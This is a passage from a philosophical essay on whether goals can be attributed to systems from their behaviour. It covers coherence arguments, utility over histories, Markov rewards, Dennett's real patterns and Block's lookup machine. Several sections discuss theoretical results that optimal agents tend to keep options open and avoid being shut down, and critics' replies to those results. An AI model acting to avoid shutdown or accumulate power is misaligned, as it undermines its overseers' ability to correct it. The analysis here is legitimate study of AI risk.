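That answer doesn't work if the configurations are histories. Suppose we run the square-root program twice and overwrite its guess during one of the runs. Both runs end with the same number, but their histories remain different because only one contains the disturbance. The runs still converge if we define the target as the set of all histories in which the latest guess is $\sqrt2$. But this groups the histories by their latest guess, which was the program's state before we added the history to it.

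### Maurice and the trip to Paris

Decision theorists encountered a similar problem with preferences. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 1993) discusses a man called Maurice. Given a choice between visiting Rome and staying home, Maurice stays home, because sightseeing bores him. Between Rome and mountaineering, he chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. But between mountaineering and staying home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. He seems to prefer home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. This violates transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

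Maurice can defend himself by distinguishing between two ways of staying at home. Let $H_R$ be staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, and $H_M$ staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. With $R$ for Rome and $M$ for mountaineering, his preferences are

$$H_R \succ R \succ M \succ H_M,$$

and the circle is gone.

Anyone can use this defence. If we can always include in an outcome the choice that led to it, no outcome appears in two different choices. A person can violate transitivity only if the B they rank below A is the same B they rank above C. Without shared outcomes, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices, for the same reason that a goal over histories rules out no behaviour in a tree where no two paths meet.

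Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. If she cares only about her location, she has spent money to end up where she started, and the airline could claim to have exploited her. But she may have wanted to visit Paris and then come home. Grace points out that a creature twitching on the ground could be explained the same way, if it happened to want exactly that series of twitches.

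Broome answers that we may treat two outcomes as different only if the difference justifies a preference. By this rule, the traveller's defence succeeds, because time in Paris is a good reason to prefer one way of ending up at home to another, but the twitching creature's defence fails unless there is some reason to care about each twitch. Broome uses the rule against the moderate Humean, who believes that people may prefer whatever they like as long as their preferences are consistent. If Broome is right, consistency doesn't constrain anyone until we have ruled out some preferences as unreasonable in themselves.

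*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory (2017)* defends the moderate Humean. It argues that standard decision theory starts from a description that captures everything relevant to the agent, and does not assess whether that description is legitimate. This is a reasonable reply in Maurice's case, because we can ask him whether cowardice matters to him. It is less helpful with the left-turner, because an observer must supply the description from its turns alone. Broome's rule is also hard to apply here, because we would have to judge what counts as a good reason for a machine to prefer one history to another.

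### Which premise should we give up?

Every policy is optimal for some utility function over histories. We have just proved this for deterministic policies, and random ones can at least tie for optimal. So anyone who thinks that stones have no goals must deny either that every such function counts as a goal or that being optimal for a goal is enough for having it. Either way, being optimal for some such function doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. Shah concludes that we can't infer that an AI is goal-directed just because we can model it as maximising expected utility.

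It doesn't follow that nothing has goals. We can draw a curve through any set of points on a graph, but some sets of points still lie on a straight line. Similarly, the seeker has a trivial goal, as everything does, but we can also describe it as trying to find food. If the experimenters replaced the cue with a new signal that the seeker could learn, the second description would lead us to expect it to start following the new signal. Its trivial goal gives us no reason to expect anything in particular.

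Grace makes two further objections to Shah's argument. One is that expected utility theory can be informative without ruling out any behaviour, because it could still imply that some behaviours are more likely than others. The other is that a system isn't necessarily consistent just because an observer can describe it that way. Grace imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. An observer could say of either couple that they want to stay put, but the second couple will probably settle their argument eventually and drive off.

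## Which restrictions make a goal attribution informative again?

We can exclude trivial goals by limiting what a goal may assign values to. One severe limit allows values only for the state of the world at some final time $T$, regardless of how the world got there.

### Caring only about how things end

John Wentworth's "toy coherence theorem" uses this limit. The environment is an MDP in which the current state and action fully determine the next state. Each final state $X$ has a value $V(X)$, and the agent gets no reward before the end. A policy is optimal if, from every state and at every time, it reaches the most valuable final state still available. Every policy is optimal in the trivial case where all final states have the same value. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in that case.

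Wentworth's example is an agent that could move from any state to any other at each step, but always stays where it is. If it starts in $X$, it ends in $X$ although it could have ended in $Y$, so $V(X) \ge V(Y)$. If it starts in $Y$, the same reasoning gives $V(Y) \ge V(X)$. This holds for every pair of states, so all the values are equal.

We can test other policies by drawing an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ whenever the policy ends in $X$ from a position where $Y$ was still possible. Each arrow means that $V(X) \ge V(Y)$. If we can get from every final state to every other by following arrows, all the values must be equal. Otherwise, there is some group of final states that no arrow enters from outside. Giving the states in this group a value of 1 and all others 0 makes the policy optimal for a nontrivial goal.

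Suppose there are three rooms, each connected to the other two, and the agent either moves once or stays put. A policy assigns a destination to each starting room, so there are $3^3 = 27$ policies. Six of them send the agent to a different room from each starting room, and these are optimal only if the agent values all rooms equally. The other 21 never use at least one room, so they are optimal for a goal that gives unused rooms a value of 0 and the rest a value of 1. Many of these goals rate two rooms as equally good, so they predict little. Only the three policies that lead to the same room from every starting room are uniquely optimal for some goal.

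This test requires an observer to know what the agent would do from several starting points. A single run has only one final state, and we can always suppose that the agent values that state most.

The theorem also assumes no reward before the end. Otherwise we could reward the motionless agent for each step on which it stays put, as in Shah's construction, and make those rewards large enough to outweigh anything that happens later. Wentworth compares this to electric fields. With enough freedom to place charges we can produce any field, but in a region without charges only some fields are possible. Similarly, the theorem constrains agents that act now for the sake of distant results, but hardly constrains agents that care about each step as it comes.

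Wentworth expects the result to extend to policies that are only nearly optimal. If a policy always gets within $\epsilon$ of the best available value, an inconsistent choice between $X$ and $Y$ shows that their values differ by at most $\epsilon$. Uncertainty about the current state is harder to handle. The proof works backwards from the end and assigns a value to each earlier state. This no longer makes sense if the agent doesn't know which state it is in.

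Final states can also contain too little. Suppose a display in the cue maze shows the cue throughout, so that the agent sees the whole environment state, but a goal may assign values only to the agent's final position. The seeker ends in the left arm after a left cue and in the right arm after a right cue, although it could have reached either arm both times. By Wentworth's reasoning, it must value the two arms equally. The left-turner's behavior fits a clear preference for the left arm. The seeker's goal can be identified only if the final state includes the food's location.

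### Rewards along the way

Reinforcement learning usually applies an intermediate restriction, allowing rewards at every step but only Markov rewards, which ignore earlier history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards can't express some tasks. One of their examples has two states with two actions each. A policy is acceptable if it chooses action 1 in at least one state, so three of the four policies are acceptable. But if all three are optimal, switching to action 2 doesn't lower the expected return in either state, so the policy that chooses action 2 in both states is optimal too. A Markov reward can make this policy worse than the acceptable ones only if those don't have to be equally good.

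The restriction does much less to rule out trivial goals for a single policy. Shah's construction still works for any policy that responds only to the current state, so the left-turner still has a trivial goal. The restriction can rule out trivial goals only for policies that respond differently to the same state on different occasions.

Restricting rewards to depend only on states, not actions, is more effective, because the agent's best actions then depend on its environment. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) measures how much an optimal policy reveals about the environment. For any non-constant reward, an observer who starts with a uniform prior over how actions lead from state to state gains exactly $n \log m$ bits of information from seeing an optimal deterministic policy, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ the number of actions.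 With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits, the most that a choice among $4^{10}$ policies could convey.

This can't be true of a trivial goal that rewards the actions themselves. Such a goal makes the same policy optimal in every environment, so we learn nothing about the agent's environment by watching it act.

But some ordinary goals aren't about single states. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) finds similar limits on Markov rewards for tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done. Maurice's wish not to stay home when he could have gone mountaineering is modal. If we allow only Markov rewards over places, we rule out his wish as well as the twitching creature's excuse.

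### What most goals have in common

A restriction can be informative without ruling out any behaviour, if some behaviours are optimal for many more of the remaining goals than other behaviours are. Knowing that a system has a goal would then help us predict what it does, even if we didn't know which goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) proves results of this kind for MDPs with certain symmetries, including many in which the agent can be shut down. For most reward functions in these environments, it is optimal to keep options open.

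Alexander Turner later asked how far this depends on the domain of the goal. In Turner's example, the agent sees a picture of black and white pixels and has to flip one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 on the first step, it "dies", meaning its later actions don't affect what it sees. If it flips pixel 2 instead, it stays in control. If the picture has four pixels, how many goals favour pixel 2 over pixel 1?

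First suppose that goals assign utilities to observation histories. After the agent flips pixel 1, only one history is possible. After it flips pixel 2, there are four choices at each of the remaining 49 steps, so the number of possible histories is

$$N = 4^{49} \approx 3 \times 10^{29}.$$

If we shuffle a utility function's values among these $N+1$ histories in every possible way, the highest value lands on the death history in only one out of every $N+1$ shuffles. So, ignoring ties, a fraction $N/(N+1)$ of the shuffled goals favour pixel 2. This permutation argument works for any utility function. With a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, $N$ would be $10^{196}$.

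The result changes if goals can also refer to the agent's actions. A dead agent still chooses one of four actions at each step, even though the choice has no effect, so there are now $4^{49}$ histories that begin with pixel 1 and as many that begin with pixel 2. We can pair each history in the first set with one in the second and swap their utilities. This turns each goal that favours pixel 2 into one that favours pixel 1, and vice versa, so equally many goals favour each pixel. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for a typical goal over action-observation histories would look like random twitching.

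Turner's third case is a reward for the current state, averaged over an endless future in which the agent remains in its final state, so only the final picture matters. Turner counts 16 possible pictures for a surviving agent and one for a dead agent, so 16/17 of the shuffled goals would favour survival. The count for a surviving agent should be 8, because each step changes the number of black pixels by exactly one, so after 50 steps that number has the same parity as at the start. The correct share is 8/9, which is still the moderate tendency Turner describes.

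The tendency to keep options open is moderate for rewards over states, very strong for goals over observation histories, and absent for goals over action-observation histories. Adding detail to the domain strengthens the tendency as long as the agent has to survive to produce that detail. If a dead agent can produce just as much detail, surviving no longer gives an advantage.

A chess experiment by Beal and Smith shows a similar effect. They gave chess programs random values for positions, and the programs that searched more moves ahead still consistently beat those that searched fewer. A line of play that leaves a program more moves gives it more random values to choose from, and the best of many is usually higher than the best of a few. The programs therefore tended to keep their pieces mobile, which is a good way to play chess.

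Counting shuffled goals doesn't tell us how likely an actual system is to have each goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent maximises its own values and not some rearrangement of them. Suppose someone assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't show the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime, without making the person any more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad thinks the same holds for AI systems that are reasonably good at learning values. Turner, too, now considers the results on domains correct but of little practical use, because trained systems don't follow optimal policies and the rewards used in training are not their goals.

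### When the final state remembers everything

Both Wentworth's theorem and Turner's results can fail if the state keeps a record of the past. Suppose the final state in the three-room example also records the room where the agent started. There are then nine final states instead of three, and no two starting rooms can lead to the same one. For any of the 27 policies, we can give a value of 1 to the three final states it reaches and 0 to the other six. Every policy is therefore the only best policy for some goal, including the six that were previously optimal only if the agent valued all three rooms equally.

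The same thing happens in longer tasks if the final state records everything the agent did. The states then form a tree, so the arrows in Wentworth's test never form a loop, and we can always assign values that make the policy uniquely optimal. The goals are still formally over final states, but each of these states contains a history.

Turner's pixel example is just as easy to undo. If a printer connected to the agent's controls records every choice, even after the agent dies, and the final state includes the printout, then a dead agent can produce as many final states as a living one. Most goals then no longer have anything in common.

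Turner notes that an environment with time-reversible dynamics behaves this way if the agent observes it fully, because each sequence of actions leads to a different state. "Time-reversible" must mean here that the previous state and the action can be worked out from the present state alone. Being able to undo each action is not enough. An agent can undo any flip of a pixel by flipping it again, but flipping pixel 2 and then pixel 3 produces the same picture as flipping them in the opposite order. Turner's count for final states differs from the count for histories because the picture doesn't preserve this order.

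Restricting goals to final states therefore helps only if those states omit some of the past. The physical world may still contain a complete record in the positions of its atoms, but the restriction's effect depends on how much of that record the goal can refer to. As Turner points out, reversible dynamics don't remove the tendency to keep options open if the agent can't observe the full state.

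### Preferring simpler goals

We could allow goals that refer to history, but only fairly simple ones. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a device with a finite number of internal states that updates its state as events occur and rewards the agent accordingly. For example, it might give 1 for reaching an office, but nothing if the agent has stepped on a forbidden cell first. A device with one state can give any Markov reward. With more states, it can respond to certain patterns in the history, though it can't count an unlimited number of visits to a place.

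A finite device can still express many trivial goals. To reward the left-turner for behaving exactly as it does, the device needs only two states, "no departure so far" and "has departed". For a deterministic agent with $k$ memory states, $k+1$ are enough, because the device can copy the agent's memory and use the extra state to record a departure. To exclude such goals, we would have to limit the device's size or compare the complexity of different explanations.

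*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as a maximiser of expected utility. We could predict Shah's twitching robot with a program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that models the whole world, works out the effects of every possible twitch and selects the one that actually occurs would be longer and no more accurate. We can usually predict a chess program's moves with less effort by asking which move would help it win. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount.

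The same post offers a looser test, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if you can predict it best by treating it as pursuing goals. Shah replied that if we use this test to argue that advanced AI would be dangerous, the same argument applies to laptops too. Some of Shah's relatives understand their laptops best as pursuing goals, but they shouldn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. This is a good objection to the looser test, but a weaker one to the shortest-program test, which doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about laptops.

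Even the shortest program may not identify the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a person's policy completely and wants to infer what the person values. People make mistakes, so the observer has to infer both a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A pair $(p,R)$ fits the policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Any reward function fits if we choose a suitable planner.

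Preferring simple pairs doesn't solve the problem. Let $R_\pi$ be Shah's reward for doing whatever $\pi$ does. Three pairs always fit:

$$(p_\pi,\,0), \qquad (p_g,\,R_\pi), \qquad (-p_g,\,-R_\pi).$$

The planner $p_\pi$ produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is, and its pair describes the seeker as wanting nothing and following the cue anyway. The planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its pair describes the seeker as wanting to make exactly the moves it makes. The planner $-p_g$ takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its pair describes the seeker as hating those moves and always doing what it hates most.

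Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Running the planner from the simplest pair that fits on its reward function produces $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the three pairs above. None of them can therefore be much more complex than the simplest pair. This assumes a programming language in which these extra steps are short, since one could always design a language that makes the program for a chosen pair very short. The result also covers agents that respond to their whole history, because we can encode the history in the state.

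A similar argument applies to a sensible explanation $(p,R)$. If it fits, then so does $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The minus signs cancel, and adding them takes very little code. The seeker might want food and be good at finding it, or it might want to avoid food and plan so badly that it finds it every time. These explanations give the agent opposite goals, but they are almost equally simple, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

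Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the three degenerate ones. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as digits of a social security number, affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of every such bias. They support this conjecture with examples but do not prove it.

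Simplicity can still help with prediction despite these results. The shortest program that generates the seeker's moves may well compute where the food is and send the seeker there. We can rewrite it as "the agent wants to do whatever this program does", but the program inside still refers to food and predicts the same moves. Simplicity may therefore show that food is important for explaining the seeker, but not whether the seeker wants food, hates it, or has no wants at all.

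Armstrong and Mindermann say that to settle this, an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We can't learn these from behaviour alone. Suppose we assume that the seeker plans well. This excludes the explanation that it hates food, but it could still want to make exactly the moves it makes, since it achieves that goal perfectly. If we also let goals depend only on where the seeker and the food end up, and exclude indifference, the remaining goals that fit its behaviour all favour ending up with the food. We need both the assumption about competence and the restriction on the domain, because each excludes explanations that the other allows.

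### Who chooses the states?

All these restrictions depend on a list of states, and critics of Turner's results argue that we can choose the list almost at will. Suppose a student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If we include the blog in the state, different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, so a graph with loops becomes a tree. Most goals over these states then no longer favour keeping options open, even though only our description of the student's life has changed.

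Turner once accepted this objection but now rejects it. Engineers decide what information an agent receives and which actions it can take, and these decisions, together with how the task works, fix the MDP. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost can catch the player and end the game. If engineers built an agent that could distinguish five googolplex versions of this ending, and each version could be rewarded differently, most reward functions would favour running into the ghost. But Turner argues that treating the ending as five googolplex states makes a factual claim about the agent's input, and that this claim is false.

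One critic answered that this only moves the choice to an earlier stage, because somebody still has to choose the agent's input. A very crude Pac-Man agent, for example, might distinguish only the start, being caught and surviving indefinitely. Turner agrees that many designs are possible, but argues that each comes with its own model. In his view, once we have settled our beliefs about which agents people will build and which rewards they will use, we are no longer free to choose how to describe the states.

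Another critic asked about a log that records the agent's actions and affects nothing else. It seems odd that adding such a log to a large and complicated world could change what goal-directed agents tend to do. Turner responds that the log changes which goals we are counting. Most goals over the enlarged states depend on what is in the log, and as a group they don't favour any particular actions. The original goals are still included as goals that don't depend on the log, and they favour the same actions as before. The goals people would want to give an agent are much more like these original goals.

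Thorstad turns the objection into a dilemma by replacing the single state in which an agent is shut down with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most reward functions favour going there. Turner could accept this, but then engineers could make agents safe just by providing a Dreamland. Or Turner could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad finds this plausible, but it means that we can't predict what agents will do by counting states.

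Turner's reply about Pac-Man is convincing about the agent's input. Engineers can check whether an agent receives one signal or many when the game ends, and no redescription will change the answer. But the input doesn't determine which differences the goal depends on. If we give the left-turner a complete record of its run, its states form a tree by Turner's rule, but it can still ignore the record and turn left.

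## Is a goal a fact about the system or about the description?

The left-turner makes the same movements whether or not we count a record of its run as part of its state. If we can give it a different goal just by listing its states differently, the goal seems to belong to our description and not to the machine. Philosophers have had much the same argument about people. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) looks for a position between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern we see in people's behaviour exists only in the minds of observers. Such a position offers a way to reject trivial goals without giving up real ones.

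### Patterns that save work

Dennett starts with six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program drew five black bars in every picture and then added random noise, more in some pictures than in others. We can always send a picture by listing its dots, which takes 900 bits. If the picture has little noise, we can send a shorter message, such as "ten black dots, ten white dots and so on, with the following exceptions." The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that this message is no shorter than the list. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description yet.

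Goals can shorten descriptions too. If someone throws a brick at you, anyone who assumes that you see it and don't want it to hit you can predict that you will duck. Nobody could make the same prediction by tracing photons and neurotransmitters. Dennett thinks beliefs are real enough as long as talking about them lets us predict behaviour this well.

Attributing a trivial goal to an agent doesn't shorten the description of its behavior. Suppose an agent in the maze passes twenty two-way signals before it reaches the junction. There are $2^{20}$ combinations of signals, so a table of its responses takes about a million bits. If somebody filled in the table by tossing coins, it almost certainly can't be described in far fewer bits. We can still say that the agent wants to respond exactly as in the table, but then we have to send the table along with the goal. Dennett considers a similar trick,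 in which we give every possible picture a name and send only the name. It fails because there are $2^{900}$ possible pictures, so the names would need 900 bits, as many as the pictures themselves. But if the agent follows the first signal and ignores the rest, we can replace the whole table with "it wants the food, and the first signal shows where the food is".

Some trivial goals are short to state, such as the left-turner's wish to turn left, but a plain description of the movements is even shorter, as it is for Shah's twitching robot. Dennett makes the same point about a lectern in *Get Real* (1994). We can predict the lectern's behaviour as well by treating it as furniture as by saying that it wants to stay where it is. With a person, we can use the same few beliefs and desires to make any number of new predictions, most of them much better than chance.

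Leaving something out of the state can destroy such a pattern. Listing the seeker's turns over 1,000 runs takes 1,000 bits if we record nothing else, but one sentence covers them all if we also record the cues. Adding more history can't destroy a pattern, because our description can ignore the irrelevant parts, but it can make the pattern harder to find. Dennett notes that if we rewrote one of the pictures as a string of digits in base 16, we would hardly notice any pattern, although it would still be there.

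Dennett's most extreme example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. The whole grid is a perfect Markov state, because it determines everything that follows. In principle, one could build a computer in this world and have it play chess. Someone who knew only the rule could predict the computer's next move by following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, while someone who knew it was playing chess could just look for the best move. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break it, but it takes far less work. The chess player's goal is a real pattern, even though we already have a complete description that doesn't mention it.

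We can't infer what an agent wants from the saving in description length, however. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, an agent that hates food and picks the worst actions for its goals takes hardly any longer to describe than one that wants food and plans well. Dennett avoids this problem by assuming rationality. In his view, we predict people by working out what it would be rational for them to do. The observer has to supply this assumption, so even the patterns Dennett calls real depend partly on how we choose to interpret behavior.

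### A machine with a reply for everything

Behaviour can contain a pattern even if nothing inside the system works it out. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a system as an objection to the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

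A team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores this list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine picks a random conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

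In a more efficient version, the conversations form a tree, and the machine only has to keep track of its place in it. That place represents everything either side has typed, so the machine is a policy $\pi(a \mid h_t)$ written out in full, and its only processing is looking up the next line. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The same method would work for a robot. If its sensors have limited resolution, it can receive only finitely many histories in a given time, and the programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each.

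Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The brilliance of the man's play comes from the grandmasters. Block's objection also covers an identical machine that came into being by accident, without copying anyone, because its processing would be just as simple.

Nobody could build this machine. Block considers an estimate that there are $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences in an hour. This gives

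$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation such a table could cover. If speech carries $\beta \approx 16.7$ bits per second, the number of possible conversations doubles every 0.06 seconds. A table of radius $r$ that holds $\alpha r^3$ bits therefore runs out after

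$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

seconds. Shieber generously allows one bit for every cube whose sides are one Planck length, about $10^{-35}$ metres, and a radius of nearly seven billion light years. Even then, the table covers only about 37 seconds. The observable universe is several times wider than this, but a tenfold increase in the radius adds only 0.6 seconds. If the stored replies also have to reach the speaker in time, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A table with a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre would last less than six.

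Block replies to such objections that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly, then any conceivable machine with that capacity must be intelligent, whatever the laws of physics. This is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence that way. It is much weaker against someone who treats sensible replies as evidence of intelligence, because in our universe an hour of good conversation can't come from a complete list of conversations. Block also suggests that a machine might do as well as most people with a smaller set of trees and some conversational tricks. That machine would be easier to build, but it would no longer be a pure table, and the tricks might need some intelligence.

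Dennett isn't interested in what is merely logically possible. Physicists haven't decided whether an object that attracts iron but lacks the internal structure of a magnet would count as a magnet. If they found one, their theory would be in trouble, and that would matter more than what to call the object. Dennett also denies that looking up answers is a sign of mindlessness, because somebody still has to do the thinking and it doesn't matter much when. A ship's navigator relies on tables of problems already solved on land. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake at night preparing replies to things people might say to him, the jokes would still have been his.

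Block and Dennett are closer here than they seem, because both trace the machine's replies to its programmers. Block gives the machine no credit for work that others finished before the conversation began. Dennett says that inspecting the machine might leave us unsure who the intelligent agent was, but that there must have been one. They disagree partly about whether the agent's boundary should include work done in the past.

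Dennett also proposed a stricter definition, in which a system must produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. Block responds that this concedes his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition is either too strict or too weak. If a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail, since our brains may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, some version of the table may pass.

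The machine is also a hard case for the compression test. Its table has a pattern, since "it replies as Aunt Bertha would" is far shorter than a list of $10^{1500}$ conversations, even with a full description of Aunt Bertha attached. If she always steers the conversation towards her garden, so does the machine, and we can predict its replies by assuming that it wants to talk about gardens. Interpretationists, who think that having a goal is just being well described as having it, can accept this result. They can also accept that the machine isn't much like Aunt Bertha, because the two need very different descriptions if our record includes what happens between each question and its answer. So whether they share a pattern depends on whether the state we describe includes their inner workings or only what they have said and heard.

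### Four choices an observer has to make

Abel and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence affects every part of what we mean by agency. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They claim that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer has to make.

They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of what the person acts and senses with, or one more object in the surroundings.

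A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its motion, while a wall falling under a wrecking ball does not. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we use. Kenton and colleagues developed a method for finding agents in a causal model, and they point out that its results depend on the choice of variables. It may find an agent under one plausible choice but not another.

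The triviality problem supports the view that a goal is a fact about the description. We could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, unless we add a principle that rules this out, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction.

Whether an agent is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we count, and that can depend on what we include in its state. The seeker seems to change its behaviour from one run to the next if its state includes only the view from the junction, but it follows one fixed rule if the state also includes the cue. Similarly, if we take a learning agent's whole history as the input, even years of learning are part of a single fixed function from histories to actions.

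The claims about the boundary and the causal variables are better supported than the claim about goals. For the first two, we can find two reasonable choices that give different results. The argument about goals shows only that we need some principle for excluding trivial goals. The choice of principle would be arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues say it is, only if several equally good principles disagreed. If Dennett's test worked best for everyone who wanted to predict a system, observers would have no reason to reach different verdicts.

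Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not formally define a frame or prove that agency depends on one. They also have no rule for choosing between frames, although they suggest that Dennett's idea could be developed into one based on predictive or explanatory power.

### What exactly does the mouse want?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One measure they criticise is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how well you can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is optimising a utility function. The usual example is a mouse in a grid that may or may not be looking for cheese.

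They first object that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat now or be content to save the cheese for later. Each proposition added to a goal refines its domain, and it can be very hard to tell whether a system is pursuing the goal consisting of $p_1, \dots, p_n$ or the one that also includes $p_{n+1}$. The wording of a goal can also be ambiguous. If the mouse's goal is to obtain cheese, it is unclear whether the legal rights to some would satisfy it.

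Many of these questions have answers, however. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and we can find out by replacing the cheese. If the mouse goes for the new piece, it didn't want only the first. There will always be some finer distinction that we haven't tested, but a ruler marked in millimetres can't measure every difference in length either, and we don't conclude that length depends on the observer. In some cases no experiment could help, because the added proposition makes no difference to anything the mouse could do. Interpretationists will then say that there is nothing further to know about what it wants.

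Their other main objection concerns the choice of model. The diagrams behind MEG describe a single agent and leave out how other agents respond to it. Suppose two mice are after the same cheese, and mouse B sees mouse A walk away from the smell. A may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and B's best move depends on which is true. An observer modelling this has to decide whether the mice are competing and how far each one reasons about the other's reasoning. The calculations can grow exponentially, so in practice the observer has to simplify. In their view, a measurement shows only how a system relates to the modelling framework.

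Part of the difficulty comes from how Rajcic and Søgaard set up the example. Each mouse observes the other's decision, but both decide at the same time, so the diagram contains a loop. If we give each step its own variables and let each mouse respond to the other's previous move, the loop disappears. The calculations may still be too long to carry out, but a quantity that is hard to calculate can have a definite value. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

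A relation can also be objective. Whether a key opens a lock depends on both of them, but not on anyone's opinion. Similarly, once we fix a model and a set of observations, how well the model predicts them isn't up to us. Rajcic and Søgaard show that we can't measure goal-directedness without a model, which is a weaker conclusion than their title suggests. They ask researchers to make the assumptions behind such measures explicit and to use the measures in appropriate settings, not to stop using them. They would also like more simulations of how goal-directed behaviour develops among several agents.

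### Does relative mean arbitrary?

A passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train that is moving at 30. Her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform, and neither figure is more correct than the other. But this doesn't make velocity arbitrary. At everyday speeds, one rule connects the two figures,

$$v_{\text{platform}} = v_{\text{train}} + 30,$$

and observers in both places will agree about whether she bumps into the man in front of her. So we can't show that goals are arbitrary just by showing that they depend on a frame. We would also have to show that no such rules connect the frames.

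Some rules do exist. The simplest is for changing the zero point and unit of a utility function. There is also a rule for adding detail to the state. Let $f(x)$ be the coarse state that corresponds to a detailed state $x$. Any goal $u$ over coarse states then becomes a goal over detailed states:

$$u'(x) = u(f(x)).$$

When an agent's state includes its whole history, the goal "end up with the food" becomes a goal over histories that depends only on how each history ends, and every policy gets the same score as before.

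Unlike the rule for velocities, this one doesn't always work in reverse. We can translate a goal over detailed states into one over coarse states only if it gives the same value to all the detailed states that we merge. For example, "Turn to the side that the cue showed" has no counterpart among goals that mention only the agent's final position. The rule translates our old goal into the new description, but it doesn't establish whether that goal is still the best explanation of the agent's behaviour. We can still choose a new goal from the larger domain, including a trivial one.

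McGregor and colleagues provide a less obvious translation. In their framework, the observer updates an agent's imagined environment as if the agent had not yet succeeded, even if it has. We can avoid this odd assumption by altering the environment so that success can happen only once. Every policy still has the same chance of succeeding at least once, and the observer can use ordinary Bayesian updating. An observer who attributes the unusual updating and one who attributes the altered environment can translate between their descriptions and will agree about which policies are best.

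In the classic theorems of decision theory, fairly simple transformations relate the different ways of representing someone's preferences. McGregor and colleagues find that no such transformations seem to connect all the imagined environments that fit an agent. One environment might contain food, while another might just punish the agent for any departure from its policy. We can prefer the first because it gives a shorter description, but we are then choosing between two different attributions rather than translating one into the other.

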